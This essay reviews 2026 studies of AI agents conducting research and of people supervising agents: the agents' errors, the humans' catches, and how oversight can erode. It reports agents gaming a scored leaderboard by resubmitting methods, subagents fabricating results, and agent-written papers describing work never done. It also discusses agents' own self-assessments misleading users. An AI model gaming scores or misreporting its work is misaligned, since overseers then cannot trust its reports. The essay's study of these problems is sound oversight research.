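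To check whether OpenClaw was the cause, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN task with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, its developer's own scaffold. Codex reread the instructions on every turn, and whenever the agent stopped early, another copy of the model reviewed the paper and sent the agent back to work. The agent found a dataset with a naturally occurring shift, whereas Opus had relied almost entirely on artificial ones. Otherwise, the result was similar. The agent's experiments were too small, it made no new contribution, and its draft had misformatted figures and no appendices.

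It made the opposite budgeting mistake, spending the entire $3,000 in just over two days and leaving nearly 100 hours unused. It had only a few hundred dollars left when it began writing. The paper gives no grade from the original authors for this run, so the comparison depends on the judgement of Kirgis and colleagues.

Two graded papers are too few to estimate how often agents fail. Before the runs, twelve collaborators gave a median forecast of a 30 percent chance that a paper would earn at least a weak acceptance. If that forecast was right and the runs were independent, both papers would be rejected 49 percent of the time (0.7 × 0.7). The logs are more informative than the grades because the same mistakes appear in different runs.

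The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Africa wrote that the agent's paper "misses the point of our paper", which is an unfair standard because the agent had never seen that paper. He said he wouldn't put this comment in a review, and his other objections don't depend on it. Conference reviewing is notoriously inconsistent, but these reviewers were confident in their scores of 1 and 2, which are not borderline.

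The study's leaders also acknowledge their reputation for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively. They recruited collaborators with other views and published the reviews, but they could release the full logs for only one of the papers. They didn't test a human researcher on the same question with the same six-day limit. The original authors took months and used far more computing power, so some of the shortfall may reflect the deadline, although the Opus agents left much of their budget unspent.

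### The same model with a score to improve

Claude Opus 4.8 did far better in a study that gave it a number to raise. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had it work on ten alignment failures, which are ways a model behaves contrary to what its developers want. The failures included deception, giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs, and obeying instructions hidden in a document. Two of the three authors are affiliated with Anthropic, which makes Claude.

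For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. In each round, an agent read what the others had tried, proposed a training method, and described it in a short paper. Another copy of the model checked the agent's code against the rules. If the code passed, the agent spent about half an hour training a small model, and a separate program scored the result and posted it on a shared leaderboard.

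The score combined three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues calculated how much of the distance to a perfect result the method had covered:

share closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

If a model was honest in 60 percent of cases before training and 90 percent afterwards, the method closed (0.90 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60), or 75 percent, of the gap to full honesty. The overall score is the geometric mean of the shares closed on each benchmark. With shares of 0.75 and 0.12 on two benchmarks, it is √(0.75 × 0.12) = 0.30, below the ordinary average of 0.435. If a method leaves any benchmark unimproved, its overall score is zero, so an agent can't succeed by working only on the easiest one. Chen and colleagues also disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

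The agents raised the score on all ten failures. For each failure, the leading method also beat the untrained model on another benchmark that the agents never saw. The selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

Chen and colleagues then compared the agents with 28 researchers who averaged two and a half years of experience in AI safety. The researchers had up to eight hours for each idea and submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 percent of the gap for deception, while the researchers closed 20 percent.

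Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the contest was uneven. The human researchers could not test an idea and improve it, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 scored attempts. On three of the seven failures, no human idea that preserved the model's general abilities scored above zero. A single trial might have revealed a problem that the researchers could fix. Choosing the best of many noisy scores also tends to exaggerate how good the winning method is. If 150 methods were equally good and noise gave their scores a standard deviation of three points, the highest score would be about eight points too high on average. The success on the hidden benchmark suggests that the improvements are real, but the agents' lead over the researchers is probably smaller than it looks.

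### What a measurable target changes

The agents in the two studies ran on the same model, yet most of the mistakes that ruined the NeurIPS papers could do little harm here. An agent could check its score instead of judging for itself whether its work was good enough. It could pursue a bad idea for only half an hour before a better one appeared on the leaderboard. If it forgot a rule, the evaluator did not score its method. Each attempt began in a fresh session with a file of earlier results, so the agent didn't need to keep a week of work in its context.

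The agents did not try a very wide range of methods. In the attempts to stop models giving in to users' mistaken beliefs, 98 percent of the methods used the same basic technique. Sticking to similar methods hurt the TabPFN agent, which had no sign that a different direction would be better. But with a reliable score and 150 attempts, small variations on a familiar technique were enough.

People still supplied the research judgement, but they did so before the agents started, by choosing the failures, validating the benchmarks, and deciding what damage to a model was unacceptable. These choices mattered, because when Chen and colleagues gave the agents only one benchmark to improve, the resulting method did not generalise. Writing a good test can therefore replace a lot of later supervision, if somebody knows how to write one. Nobody has a comparable test for whether a question about personas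 is interesting, and Chen and colleagues limit their claims to failures that benchmarks or automated audits can measure.

They also tested one form of human guidance. In 30 runs, an agent had to start by faithfully trying one of the researchers' ideas, and in 30 others it chose its own direction. The two groups did about equally well. This is evidence that an expert's initial suggestion doesn't help on such tasks, but the runs didn't test correction, since nobody commented on the agents' work once it was under way. Both groups had also read the same research literature, so the experts' ideas probably overlapped with what the agents already knew, whereas the agents wouldn't know a company's private definitions or the history of a particular dataset.

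An agent whose work is scored can also exploit the score. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4 percent). In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted the same method to try to get a higher score by chance. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating of this kind in the shadow evaluations. Subagents gave false results five times, and the main agent caught all five.

### Newer agents on open questions

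Kirgis and colleagues plan further shadow evaluations with newer models. In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran a related test on nine agents, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Ten scientists, most of them connected with US national laboratories, proposed 15 follow-ups to their own papers in fields such as plasma physics and quantum computing. They also listed the conditions a successful follow-up would have to meet. None of the agents' 135 papers met all of these conditions.

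From the start, the agents had the original paper's code and data, and their instructions contained the research direction, the knowledge needed to pursue it, and everything the grader would check. They had nearly all the information they needed, so a person who only repeated what the scientists wanted would not have fixed the papers. Lee and colleagues also set no time limit and restarted agents that had stopped too soon. In the logs, they found some familiar weaknesses, including agents checking their own work leniently and backtracking too little.

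The standard was strict, since a paper failed if it missed a single condition, and Lee and colleagues report no attempts by human researchers. The honesty check failed 114 of the papers, most often because they described work the agent had never done. GPT-6 Astra passed on 11 of its 15 papers, GPT-5.6 Sol on six and Claude Opus 5.5 on four. This suggests rapid progress on honest reporting, but GPT-6 Astra was also the judge, so its lead is somewhat suspect.

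Larger collections of agent-written research show a similar weakness in choosing what to study. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* describes 936 studies that agents produced over 12 weeks, after people had chosen only the broad themes. The agents' studies scored higher than recent human papers for rigour but lower for novelty. About 20 percent introduced a new method, concept or problem, compared with 89 percent of the human papers. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), two newer models reviewed five agent-written papers and also rated them much higher for correctness than for novelty. Language models did the rating in both cases, and they may miss errors that an expert would catch. In the larger study, reviewing agents that ran the code found flaws that agents reading only the text had missed.

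## A scientist and a team of agents at an X-ray instrument

In *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation*, Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues (2026) studied one scientist directing a team of AI agents through three sessions at an X-ray instrument, more than 50 active hours in all. For each error in the transcripts, they identified who introduced it, who noticed it and who repaired it. The study had both a person in charge and a complete written record, whereas the agents in the shadow evaluations had nobody to steer them and ATRIA's researchers described their steering mostly from memory.

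### The sample and the instrument

The instrument is at the National Synchrotron Light Source II, part of Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State. A synchrotron is a ring in which electrons travel at nearly the speed of light and give off intense X-rays. The main sample consisted of tiny semiconductor rods that had packed themselves into a regular arrangement called a superlattice. X-rays passing through it scatter into a pattern of bright spots that shows how far apart the rods are and which way they point.

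The rods pack differently across the sample. In some places they stand upright, parallel to the beam, and form a hexagonal structure whose pattern has six-fold symmetry. In others they lie flat in layers, and the pattern from this lamellar structure has two-fold symmetry. The scientist wanted to map these differences. Time at a synchrotron is scarce, so a program chose the most useful place for each new measurement instead of measuring every point.

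The program relied on a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the result at every unmeasured position and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. One of the rules the team used for choosing a position is called the upper confidence bound:

score = predicted value + k × uncertainty

Suppose the predicted brightness is 10 at one position, with an uncertainty of 1, and 7 at another, with an uncertainty of 3. If k is 1, the scores are 11 and 10, and the program measures the first position. If k is 2, the scores are 12 and 13, and it measures the second, where the prediction is less certain. The program looks for high values of whatever quantity it has been given, so if that quantity is high in a part of the sample nobody cares about, the program keeps going back there.

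### How the scientist steered

A lead agent took the scientist's instructions and divided the work among four specialists. The operator agent ran the instrument, the analysis agent turned images into numbers, the sampling agent managed the Gaussian process, and the writing agent made figures and reports. The agents ran in Claude Code and mostly used Claude Opus 4.8, the model that had written the research papers experts rejected.

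The agents wrote, launched and repaired three ordinary programs to take the measurements, rather than handling each one themselves. In each loop, the first program picked a position, the second moved the sample and recorded an image, and the third extracted the numbers the first needed to pick the next position.

The scientist typed requests in plain English, including 23 changes to the loop while it was running, such as a new goal, a different search region or a smaller step. The median time from a request to the first measurement made with the change was 22 minutes. One elaborate change, which made the program follow the orientation of two structures at once, took 47 minutes. Each session took 100 to 133 minutes to set up. Luthra and colleagues say a basic setup used to take about six hours and three experts, although they didn't time the old method alongside the new one.

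The speed also changed what a person could check. Brookhaven National Laboratory's *A VISION for an AI Lab Partner* describes an earlier assistant that turned a spoken or typed command into code, which the user could review before running it. Over the three sessions, the new agents made 445 edits to the loop's programs and changed about 27,000 lines. A scientist could hardly read all that during an experiment, and this scientist caught errors mostly in the results, especially in the writing agent's figures.

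### How the audit traced an error

Claude Opus 5.5 read the transcripts and sorted the participants' contributions into ideas, decisions, findings and corrections. It then linked each correction into a chain. In one chain, the scientist named the wrong data folder, and the lead agent noticed and corrected the mistake.

The audit covers only what participants wrote to each other. It misses any mistake an agent caught in its private reasoning before sending a message, and any wrong instruction the scientist deleted before sending it.

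The agents and the auditing model all come from Anthropic, but two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, also checked the 392 corrections. They rejected a chain if any link was wrong. GPT-5.6 Sol confirmed 84 percent of the chains, and GPT-6 Astra confirmed 79 percent. A person checked 21 chains and confirmed 18, including both of the chains that GPT-5.6 Sol rejected among those 21. The study's two human checkers share initials with two of its authors, so they were probably not outsiders.

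The label on any single correction may therefore be wrong, but the totals are more stable. At least two participants were involved in 59 to 68 percent of corrections, depending on the session, and the range was 58 to 70 percent when Luthra and colleagues counted only the chains that both OpenAI models had confirmed.

### Who caught the errors

The table divides all the corrections in each session by who first caught the error.

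| | Session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All corrections | 87 | 162 | 143 |
| Participants caught their own errors | 34 (39%) | 41 (25%) | 54 (38%) |
| Scientist caught another's error | 16 (18%) | 13 (8%) | 26 (18%) |
| Lead agent caught another's error | 16 (18%) | 40 (25%) | 32 (22%) |
| Specialist agents caught another's error | 21 (24%) | 68 (42%) | 31 (22%) |

The last three rows include 36 errors that the audit could not trace to any message. In the first and third sessions, the scientist caught about as many errors by others as the lead agent did. The labels are too uncertain to support strong conclusions from the difference between 18 and 22 percent.

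These are shares of all corrections, so they don't directly show how many of the agents' errors the scientist caught. The audit traced 335 errors to agents. The scientist caught 53 of them, or 16 percent, and the agents caught the other 282 themselves. Finding most of the errors therefore didn't require a person, although the ones left for the scientist may have mattered most, since the audit doesn't weigh errors by their consequences. In each session, between 32 and 41 percent of corrections required no repair because someone had only said something false.

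The scientist's share was lowest in the second session, probably because of the lead agent's limited memory. Its context could hold only a fifth as much text as in the other sessions, and the scaffold condensed its record 21 times instead of once or twice. The specialists caught 43 of the lead agent's 73 errors, and the scientist caught four. Many of the errors were false statements about the specialists' own programs, so the useful contextual knowledge was about what each program was doing at that moment, and the specialists had more of it than the scientist did.

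The scientist made only one recorded repair in the three sessions, to the software connecting the agents to the instrument. Repairs reported in the same message as the correction weren't attributed to anyone, so the count could miss a few. Still, like ATRIA's researchers, the scientist nearly always gave the agents information and left the work to them.

### Measurements of the wrong structure

At one point the scientist noticed that the measurements had shifted towards the hexagonal structure instead of the lamellar one. A bias in the rule for choosing positions was sending the instrument to the wrong parts of the sample. A bias like this produces no error message, because every program runs as written. After the scientist pointed out the shift, the lead agent and the sampling agent found and corrected the bias.

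Noticing this took expertise in X-ray scattering as well as common sense, because an ordinary adult looking at the same data would not know that six-fold symmetry indicates hexagonal packing. The observer also had to know which structure the experiment was supposed to follow, which is contextual knowledge, and had to be paying attention while the measurements came in. The agents had the images and presumably knew the goal, so it isn't clear that they lacked any fact. They may simply not have compared the two.

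Luthra and colleagues suggest that agent teams could open autonomous experiments to scientists with less expertise, since the agents do the programming. This catch is a reason for caution, because a novice might get the instrument running in two hours and then spend the rest of the session measuring the wrong structure. The researchers themselves say that scientists still have to understand what evidence would show the agents' work is correct.

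### Positions stuck on a grid

The scientist caught a second error in the third session. The scientist had asked for a minimum step of 0.01 mm between measurements, and the lead agent confirmed that setting. But a figure made by the writing agent showed the measured positions still on a 0.05 mm grid. The program had the right number in its settings but wasn't using it. The sampling agent then corrected the code.

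Spotting the problem took attention more than expertise. Anyone who knew the requested step and looked closely at the figure's axes could have seen it without knowing anything about nanoparticles. It also took some common sense, since most adults know that turning on a switch doesn't guarantee that the light comes on, and the lead agent had checked only the equivalent of the switch.

The error may not have done much damage. The X-ray beam was 0.1 to 0.2 mm wide, so neighbouring measurements on a 0.05 mm grid already overlapped heavily, and a finer grid would have added less detail than one might expect from its spacing. A short program that compared the measured positions with the setting could also have caught the fault without a person. Luthra and colleagues recommend automatic checks for operational problems and human judgement for scientific interpretation. The grid error was an operational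 problem, but somebody has to think of the check before the fault occurs.

In both cases the scientist pointed out that something looked wrong, and the agents found the cause. Likewise, when the scientist noticed an implausible value for the rods' orientation, the lead agent traced it to the use of the wrong image. ATRIA's researchers, by contrast, often had to diagnose problems themselves. The scientist here didn't need to, probably because the agents could inspect the code and files for the cause.

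The scientist also noticed things that weren't errors. Measurement 460, for example, seemed to have a peak that its neighbours lacked. The analysis agent didn't look for the peak until the scientist pointed it out. Its first script missed the peak, but the agent then saw roughly where it was in a plot of the measurement laid over its neighbours, and wrote a second script that located it accurately. The team later used the peak to steer the measurements.

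### The scientist's own errors

The audit traced 21 errors to the scientist, 5 to 6 percent of the corrections in each session. The lead agent caught 14 of these errors, the specialists caught five, and the scientist caught two.

Luthra and colleagues describe most of the scientist's errors as slips, misreadings of status or inaccurate estimates. Besides naming the wrong folder, the scientist gave a value for the scattering angle scale that was wrong by a factor of ten. The lead agent noticed the error, and the analysis agent confirmed it. The scientist also supplied the nominal distance between the sample and the detector, and the analysis agent used measurements of silver behenate, a standard calibration material, to show that this distance was inaccurate. In the third session, the scientist said the team had not yet collected any data, and the lead agent pointed to the files on the disk.

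It is hard to say whether the scientist was more or less reliable than the agents. The scientist sent 16 to 19 percent of the messages and made 5 to 6 percent of the errors, which is fewer errors per message than the agents made. But the scientist's messages were short and made up less than 1 percent of the text, so the scientist made far more errors relative to the amount of text. Neither comparison is quite fair, because a one-line instruction and a page of analysis offer different opportunities to be wrong.

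It is encouraging that the agents didn't just accept what the person in charge told them, but all four errors conflicted with something they could look up, such as a file or a calibration. If the scientist had misjudged which structure was worth following, the agents would have had no file to check that decision against, and they might have carried it out perfectly. The human errors in the record may therefore look like harmless slips partly because those are the errors agents can catch.

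The scientist's authority may have influenced the team more than the quality of the ideas did. The team adopted about four fifths of the scientist's ideas but only about two thirds of the lead agent's. Among the ideas that reached the code, 96 of the scientist's 177 (54 percent) led to a recorded finding, compared with 222 of the lead agent's 337 (66 percent). A finding is a crude measure of an idea's value, and the scientist may have proposed harder things, but the higher adoption rate doesn't show that the scientist had better ideas.

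### Corrections by hand

*Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) measured the quality of human corrections much more precisely, but in a very different setting, robot learning. The researchers asked eight people to watch a simulated robot arm learn three tasks and to take control when it was failing or getting nowhere. People steered for about 40,000 of the recorded steps. The researchers scored each human action by dividing the number of steps needed to reach the goal after it by the number needed after the best action, as estimated from a well-trained control program. Corrections averaged 3.16, so if the best action would leave 20 steps, an average correction would leave about 63. Demonstrations, in which people did the task from the start, averaged 1.91. In 30.1 percent of takeovers, the arm ended up farther from its goal. Even so, the person's action was better than the robot's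 in 51.8 to 69.9 percent of corrections, so the help was worth having on average.

These figures don't carry over to the scientist at the synchrotron. The participants steered with a hand controller, so their score depended on dexterity as well as judgement. The robot's control program was not a language model and couldn't discuss a correction. The scoring may also have been harsh, because people sometimes used a different but workable strategy, such as grasping an object from the other side. Teegavarapu and colleagues found that people tended to step in after progress had stalled, so they were often right that something was wrong even when their remedy was poor. The scientist at Brookhaven could report a problem and leave the remedy to the agents, which is easier.

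### Errors that nobody caught

Luthra and colleagues warn that their findings come from a single scientist, one instrument and one agent platform. Another scientist might have missed the shift towards the hexagonal structure or noticed the grid an hour sooner.

The record also leaves out errors that nobody caught. If the agents made 400 errors and the team found 335 of them, the scientist's 53 catches would be 13 percent of the total. If the agents made 1,000, the scientist's share would be 5 percent. The audit also leaves out the times when the scientist overruled an agent that was right, unless somebody noticed, so we don't know how often the scientist corrected errors or introduced them.

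This case also had no comparison session without the scientist, so we can't tell whether the agents would have found the stuck grid themselves the next time they plotted the positions or finished the session without noticing it. The test with copied sessions that would suit ATRIA is harder to run at a synchrotron, because a team can copy the agents' files but not the sample, which may change while the beam is on it, and there is usually only one instrument to share.

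A simulated instrument would avoid the problem. A team could measure a sample densely once, store the results, and let agents request measurements from them, with a scientist in some runs and without one in others. The team could also plant faults in the programs beforehand, including a step setting that has no effect and a rule that favours the wrong structure. Because the team would know every fault, it could count the ones that nobody found.

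## People supervising agents on the web

The scientist at Brookhaven was an expert with limited time on an expensive instrument, so they had good reason to pay attention. Supervising an agent that shops or looks up flights doesn't take that kind of expertise. Common sense is enough to notice when the agent has opened the wrong page, and users know better than anyone what they want. But watching an agent is dull, and people use agents so that they can do something else.

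In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) recorded how 20 people supervised a web agent. Each person did 20 tasks, for 400 runs in total. Ten tasks were the same for everyone, such as finding a round trip from Phoenix to Miami for at most $2,000, and each participant chose the other ten. The agent, CowPilot, is a Chrome extension and ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. It highlighted each action before taking it. The user could let it continue, pause it, or do some steps by hand and then hand back control.

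People did little of the work themselves. On the set tasks, the agent took an average of 7.1 actions and the person 1.6. On the tasks people chose, the averages were 6.1 and 0.9. These averages imply about 500 human actions in total, but the paper reports 1,476, which doesn't fit its other statistics. The paper doesn't give the number of separate interventions, each of which could include several actions.

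The average set task took 117 seconds. The user's own actions took 24 seconds of that, but the user had to watch for most of the task. When asked whether they had finished faster than they would have without the agent, participants averaged 4.05 on a seven-point scale, which is almost exactly neutral.

### Why people stepped in

Guo and colleagues asked participants why they had intervened. The table lists the main reasons and what the person contributed in each case.

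| Reason | Example | What the person contributed |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong or premature action | The agent chose a location filter before finishing a product search | Common sense about the order of steps |
| Loop | The agent kept repeating an action that didn't work | A few steps to get it moving |
| Overlooked instruction | The agent ignored a request for shoes "under $100" | A reminder |
| Unstated preference | The agent chose a brand of toothpaste the user didn't want | Contextual knowledge |
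| Page the agent couldn't handle | A drop-down menu, or a CAPTCHA (a test meant to keep programs out) | The step itself |
| Risk of a serious mistake | The user stopped the agent before it could do something irreversible | Caution, often learned from an earlier failed attempt |

Only the toothpaste example clearly involves contextual knowledge. The shoe example looks similar, but the agent already knew the price limit, so a full-information condition would not have prevented the mistake. When the agent is stuck in a loop or at a CAPTCHA, the person gets it past the obstacle without telling it anything about the task.

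Even the missing preference would have been hard for users to state in advance. Participants said they often didn't specify a brand until they saw the agent choosing one they didn't want. An agent that asks questions before it starts would have to include one about the brand, and the user would have to know the answer before seeing the options.

Guo and colleagues don't report how often each reason occurred, but their action counts give an indirect clue. People took about 22 actions for every 100 by the agent on the set tasks, and only 16 on tasks they had chosen. Private preferences should matter more in people's own tasks than in a search for flights that nobody intends to take, so much of the help probably had little to do with preferences. However, the chosen tasks were shorter, and more than half were requests for information, so the agent may have had less to get wrong.

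A current model would probably get stuck less often than GPT-4o did. It still wouldn't know which toothpaste to buy.

### Four patterns of supervision

Guo and colleagues compared users by how often they intervened, how much of the work they did, how late in the task they acted, and whether they gave control back to the agent. Suppose a run has ten actions, and the user performs the fifth and sixth before the agent finishes the task. The user has intervened once in ten actions, taken two actions to the agent's eight, acted on average 55 percent of the way through, and given back control.

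An algorithm then sorted the 20 people into four groups. Hands-off users rarely intervened. Collaborative users intervened selectively and relatively early, then usually let the agent continue. Hands-on users intervened often, did more of the work, and passed control back and forth with the agent. Takeover users intervened rarely and late, then tended to finish the task themselves.

The groups are useful descriptions, but they aren't evidence of four natural types of supervisor, because the researchers told the algorithm to find four groups. With 20 people, each group contains five on average. It is also unclear how well the hands-off users were supervising, because the record of their actions would look the same whether their agent made no mistakes or they missed its mistakes.

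### When a person takes over

A user who takes over from the agent may complete the task without telling the agent anything. The agent will then probably get stuck again the next time it encounters the same menu.

Companies can also plan for takeover from the start. In 2026 Meta tested having people make phone calls for its Muse agent. A caller can use common sense throughout the conversation, for example to judge whether a table at half past seven is close enough when the restaurant has none at seven. Human callers may well be worth paying for, but a successful call, like any successful takeover, doesn't show what the agent lacked. Comparing human calls with AI calls shows which work better. It helps explain the difference only if both callers start with the same information about what the user wants.

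### Predicting when a person will step in

If an agent could predict when its user was about to intervene, it could stop and ask then, and the user wouldn't have to watch the other steps. Guo and colleagues trained models to make this prediction before each action. They left out the hands-off users, who never intervened in the data used for training and testing. Users had intervened at 37 of the 251 test steps. The counts in the table are calculated from the rates in the paper.

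| | Interventions predicted | False alarms | Steps classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 0 of 37 | 0 | 85.3% |
| Always ask | 37 of 37 | 214 | 14.7% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12 of 37 | 55 | 68.1% |
| Gemma 27B before training | 34 of 37 | about 190 | 23.9% |
| Gemma 27B after training | 8 of 37 | 8 | 85.3% |

Guo and colleagues report that training improved accuracy by 61.4 to 63.4 percent. These are percentage points, since the lower figure is Gemma's rise from 23.9 to 85.3 percent. The untrained Gemma scored so low because it asked for user input at nearly every step. After training, it was as accurate as a program that never asks. It was still more useful, because half of its requests came at steps where the user had intervened, but it missed 29 of the 37 interventions.

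The researchers then built the prediction into the agent and called the new version PlowPilot. Sixteen people used it and rated it an average of 36.8 percent higher than earlier participants had rated CowPilot. The average rating for whether the agent saved time rose from 4.05 to 5.25. Only four of the 16 had used both versions, so the comparison is mostly between different people.

These are ratings of how useful the agent felt. The paper doesn't report how many tasks people completed correctly with each version, so we can't say that prediction made the agent more accurate. People may also have liked PlowPilot because it interrupted them less, whether or not it chose the right moments. A version that asked equally rarely but at random moments would have been a good comparison.

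A more basic problem with learning from interventions is that the training data show only when people stepped in, not when they should have. If a user overlooked a mistake, the model learned that no help was needed at that step. The method therefore depends on how well users notice mistakes.

### Finding errors in an agent's record

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, measured this in three studies with 12 people each, all employees of a large technology company who had used agents before. The agent was Magentic-UI, a Microsoft Research system that can browse the web and run code. It shows its plan, a description of every action, summaries, screenshots and a final answer.

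In the opening study, participants ran three tasks at once, as people might at work, and could change the plan or take over the browser. Among finished attempts, participants and the agent together got one of nine pizza orders wrong, five of ten tuna recipe collections, and ten of twelve calculations of whether annual aquarium passes would save a family money.

In six of the aquarium runs, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none got the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, whose residents pay a different price. Where the family lives is contextual knowledge that any real customer has. Only two participants noticed the assumption, one because the agent asked and the other because they happened to be watching. Both then asked for resident prices, but the agent failed to provide them. So a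 user can supply the missing fact and still not get a correct result.

Some participants noticed a problem and let it pass. One saw that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website, remarked that this "kinda defeats the point", and decided to trust it anyway. Others changed their minds about what they wanted as the agent worked, and it would be harsh to call this a failure of supervision. One, for example, noticed that a recipe was missing but thought five out of six was good enough.

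Full records were long and repetitive, so the researchers tried three kinds of summary. A flowchart showed the agent's steps. A short text linked its claims to screenshots. A specification listed the task's requirements, marked whether the agent had met each one, and stated the agent's assumptions. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants judged it correctly in 39 percent of cases with the flowchart, 52 percent with the linked text and 65 percent with the specification. Participants also took the longest with the specification, at almost nine minutes per task. Each summary was used with different tasks, which may account for part of the difference.

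People who accepted wrong answers often said the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart makes this mistake more likely, because finding the right page on the right website is sensible even if the agent then copies the wrong number.

In the last study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues added a specification to the ordinary record and linked each requirement to the supporting evidence. Each participant judged four results with the ordinary record and four with the new display, and half of the results in each set were wrong. Participants could use the web freely, had about five minutes per result, and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. The counts in the first two rows are calculated from the paper's averages.

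| | Ordinary record | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong results detected | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right results rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time per result | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
| Average time when detecting an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence after detecting an error | 3.5 | 4.2 |
| Confidence after missing an error | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The new display helped people detect errors about 40 seconds faster, but they didn't detect any more of them. It also made them more confident, especially when they were wrong. With the new display, people who had accepted a wrong result were more confident than people who had correctly rejected one. The study had only 12 participants, so the sizes of these effects are very uncertain, but with both displays, people's confidence was an unreliable sign of whether they were right.

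The green check marks may be partly responsible. The researchers prepared the displays by hand from the agent's own account, so if the agent had wrongly recorded a requirement as met, the display showed it as met. A real system that relied on the agent's account would do the same, leaving the user to check the agent's work against the agent's own assessment.

The 54 percent rate measures only how often participants detected errors. After rejecting a result, someone still has to find the right one, as the aquarium task showed. The participants also checked more carefully than many users would, since finding errors was their only task for an hour. On the other hand, they were judging other people's errands. Parents planning their own visit to the aquarium would be more likely to notice that the agent had the wrong state.

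### Whether agents weaken their supervisors

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that these failures of supervision will get worse with use. An agent produces plans, reasoning and actions faster than a person can review them, and it repeatedly asks for permission. Most requests are harmless, so users get into the habit of approving them. Users also do less of the underlying work, so they lose practice and become less able to recognise mistakes. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this "irony of automation" in 1983, observing that operators become less prepared for a system's rare failures as it does more on its own.

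Mitchell and colleagues also describe the risk of a feedback loop, though they give no example of a system in which it has happened. Developers use people's approvals to evaluate agents and may use them in training. A tired user approves whatever reads smoothly, so an agent trained on those approvals would learn to write confident, easily skimmed summaries, which would make the next user even less careful. Training on interventions, as Guo and colleagues did, could have a similar effect, because a model that learns from inattentive users will learn to leave them alone.

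The paper states a position and contains no new experiments. Its claims about attention and about lost skill need separate evidence.

#### Attention

Some of the evidence on attention comes from *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), a study of people using a coding agent rather than a web agent. Thirty-six people each used the agent to write six short Python functions. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed a visible check in two, and contained a defect that the checks didn't reveal in the other two. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functionality, but they repaired just 28 of 71 hidden defects. In 34 of the 43 cases where they didn't repair the defect, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

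In 65 of the 71 cases, people did some checking of the code beyond what the task required before accepting it, but often it was the wrong kind. In one task, the agent's code for a member's bill ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. In 23 cases, people only made general checks, such as asking the agent to check its own code. In five others, they ran a test that exposed the defect but didn't realise what the result meant.

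A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. They repaired 12 of 24 silent defects that came in the next task, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. Only six people were in the second group, and some defects were much harder to find than others, so this is weak evidence at most. Across the whole study, it made no difference whether the visible failure came before or after the silent defect.

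#### Skill

In the same study, beginners repaired 17 percent of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39 percent and advanced programmers 57 percent. Supervision would therefore suffer if using agents eroded programming skill. But people with more experience of agents were neither better nor worse at finding defects than people with less. This suggests that using agents neither erodes programming skill nor makes up for a lack of it, but the evidence is weak because participants described their own experience and the study lasted only one session.

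Mitchell and colleagues rely mainly on research about activities other than supervising agents as evidence for the loss of skill itself. They cite an observational study of doctors who had used AI during colonoscopies, and a study that found reduced connectivity in the brains of people writing essays with a language model. An observational study can't easily rule out other reasons for a decline, and reduced connectivity while someone uses a tool doesn't by itself show that they have lost an ability. They also cite users' own accounts of struggling to stay engaged, which are closer to the subject but don't measure performance.

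They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise, often as part of a long plan. This difference is real, but it doesn't show that people can't learn. In the coding study, participants saw their results after the first three tasks, and the share of silent defects they repaired rose from 28 percent to 51 percent. They may have improved because they became used to the setting or started to expect a trap.

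Some of the remedies Mitchell and colleagues propose would also produce the missing evidence. An employer could have supervisors regularly do the work without AI, which would maintain their skill and reveal any decline. It could also plant known errors in an agent's output and count how many the supervisors catch, as airports do when they insert images of weapons into X-ray scans of luggage. If a failure keeps people alert for only one task, the planted errors would need to be frequent.

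### When involvement raises success

In several other studies, however, people made agents more successful. According to Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, earlier work on CowPilot, Magentic-UI and a similar system, Cocoa, found that agents did better with human involvement than alone. Agents also did better with both real and simulated users in experiments with Collaborative Gym, a test environment for people and agents working together, even though communication broke down in 65 percent of the cases with real users.

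These results are compatible with poor error detection, because a person can raise an agent's success rate considerably by fixing obvious failures while missing about half of the errors that look like finished work. A user will almost certainly notice when an agent is stuck on a menu or going in circles, and a few clicks may turn a certain failure into a success. An estimated ticket price in a tidy final answer is much easier to miss. As agents get better at menus, fewer of their failures will be obvious, and supervisors will have to find more of the errors that people in these studies tended to miss.

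The gains also come from comparing a person and an agent against the agent alone, whereas Mitchell and colleagues are concerned with how months of use affect the person. Participants in the study by Guo and colleagues took 60 to 90 minutes on average to complete all 20 tasks, which is too short for their shopping skills to decline.

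## Incidents in which a person's instruction did not hold

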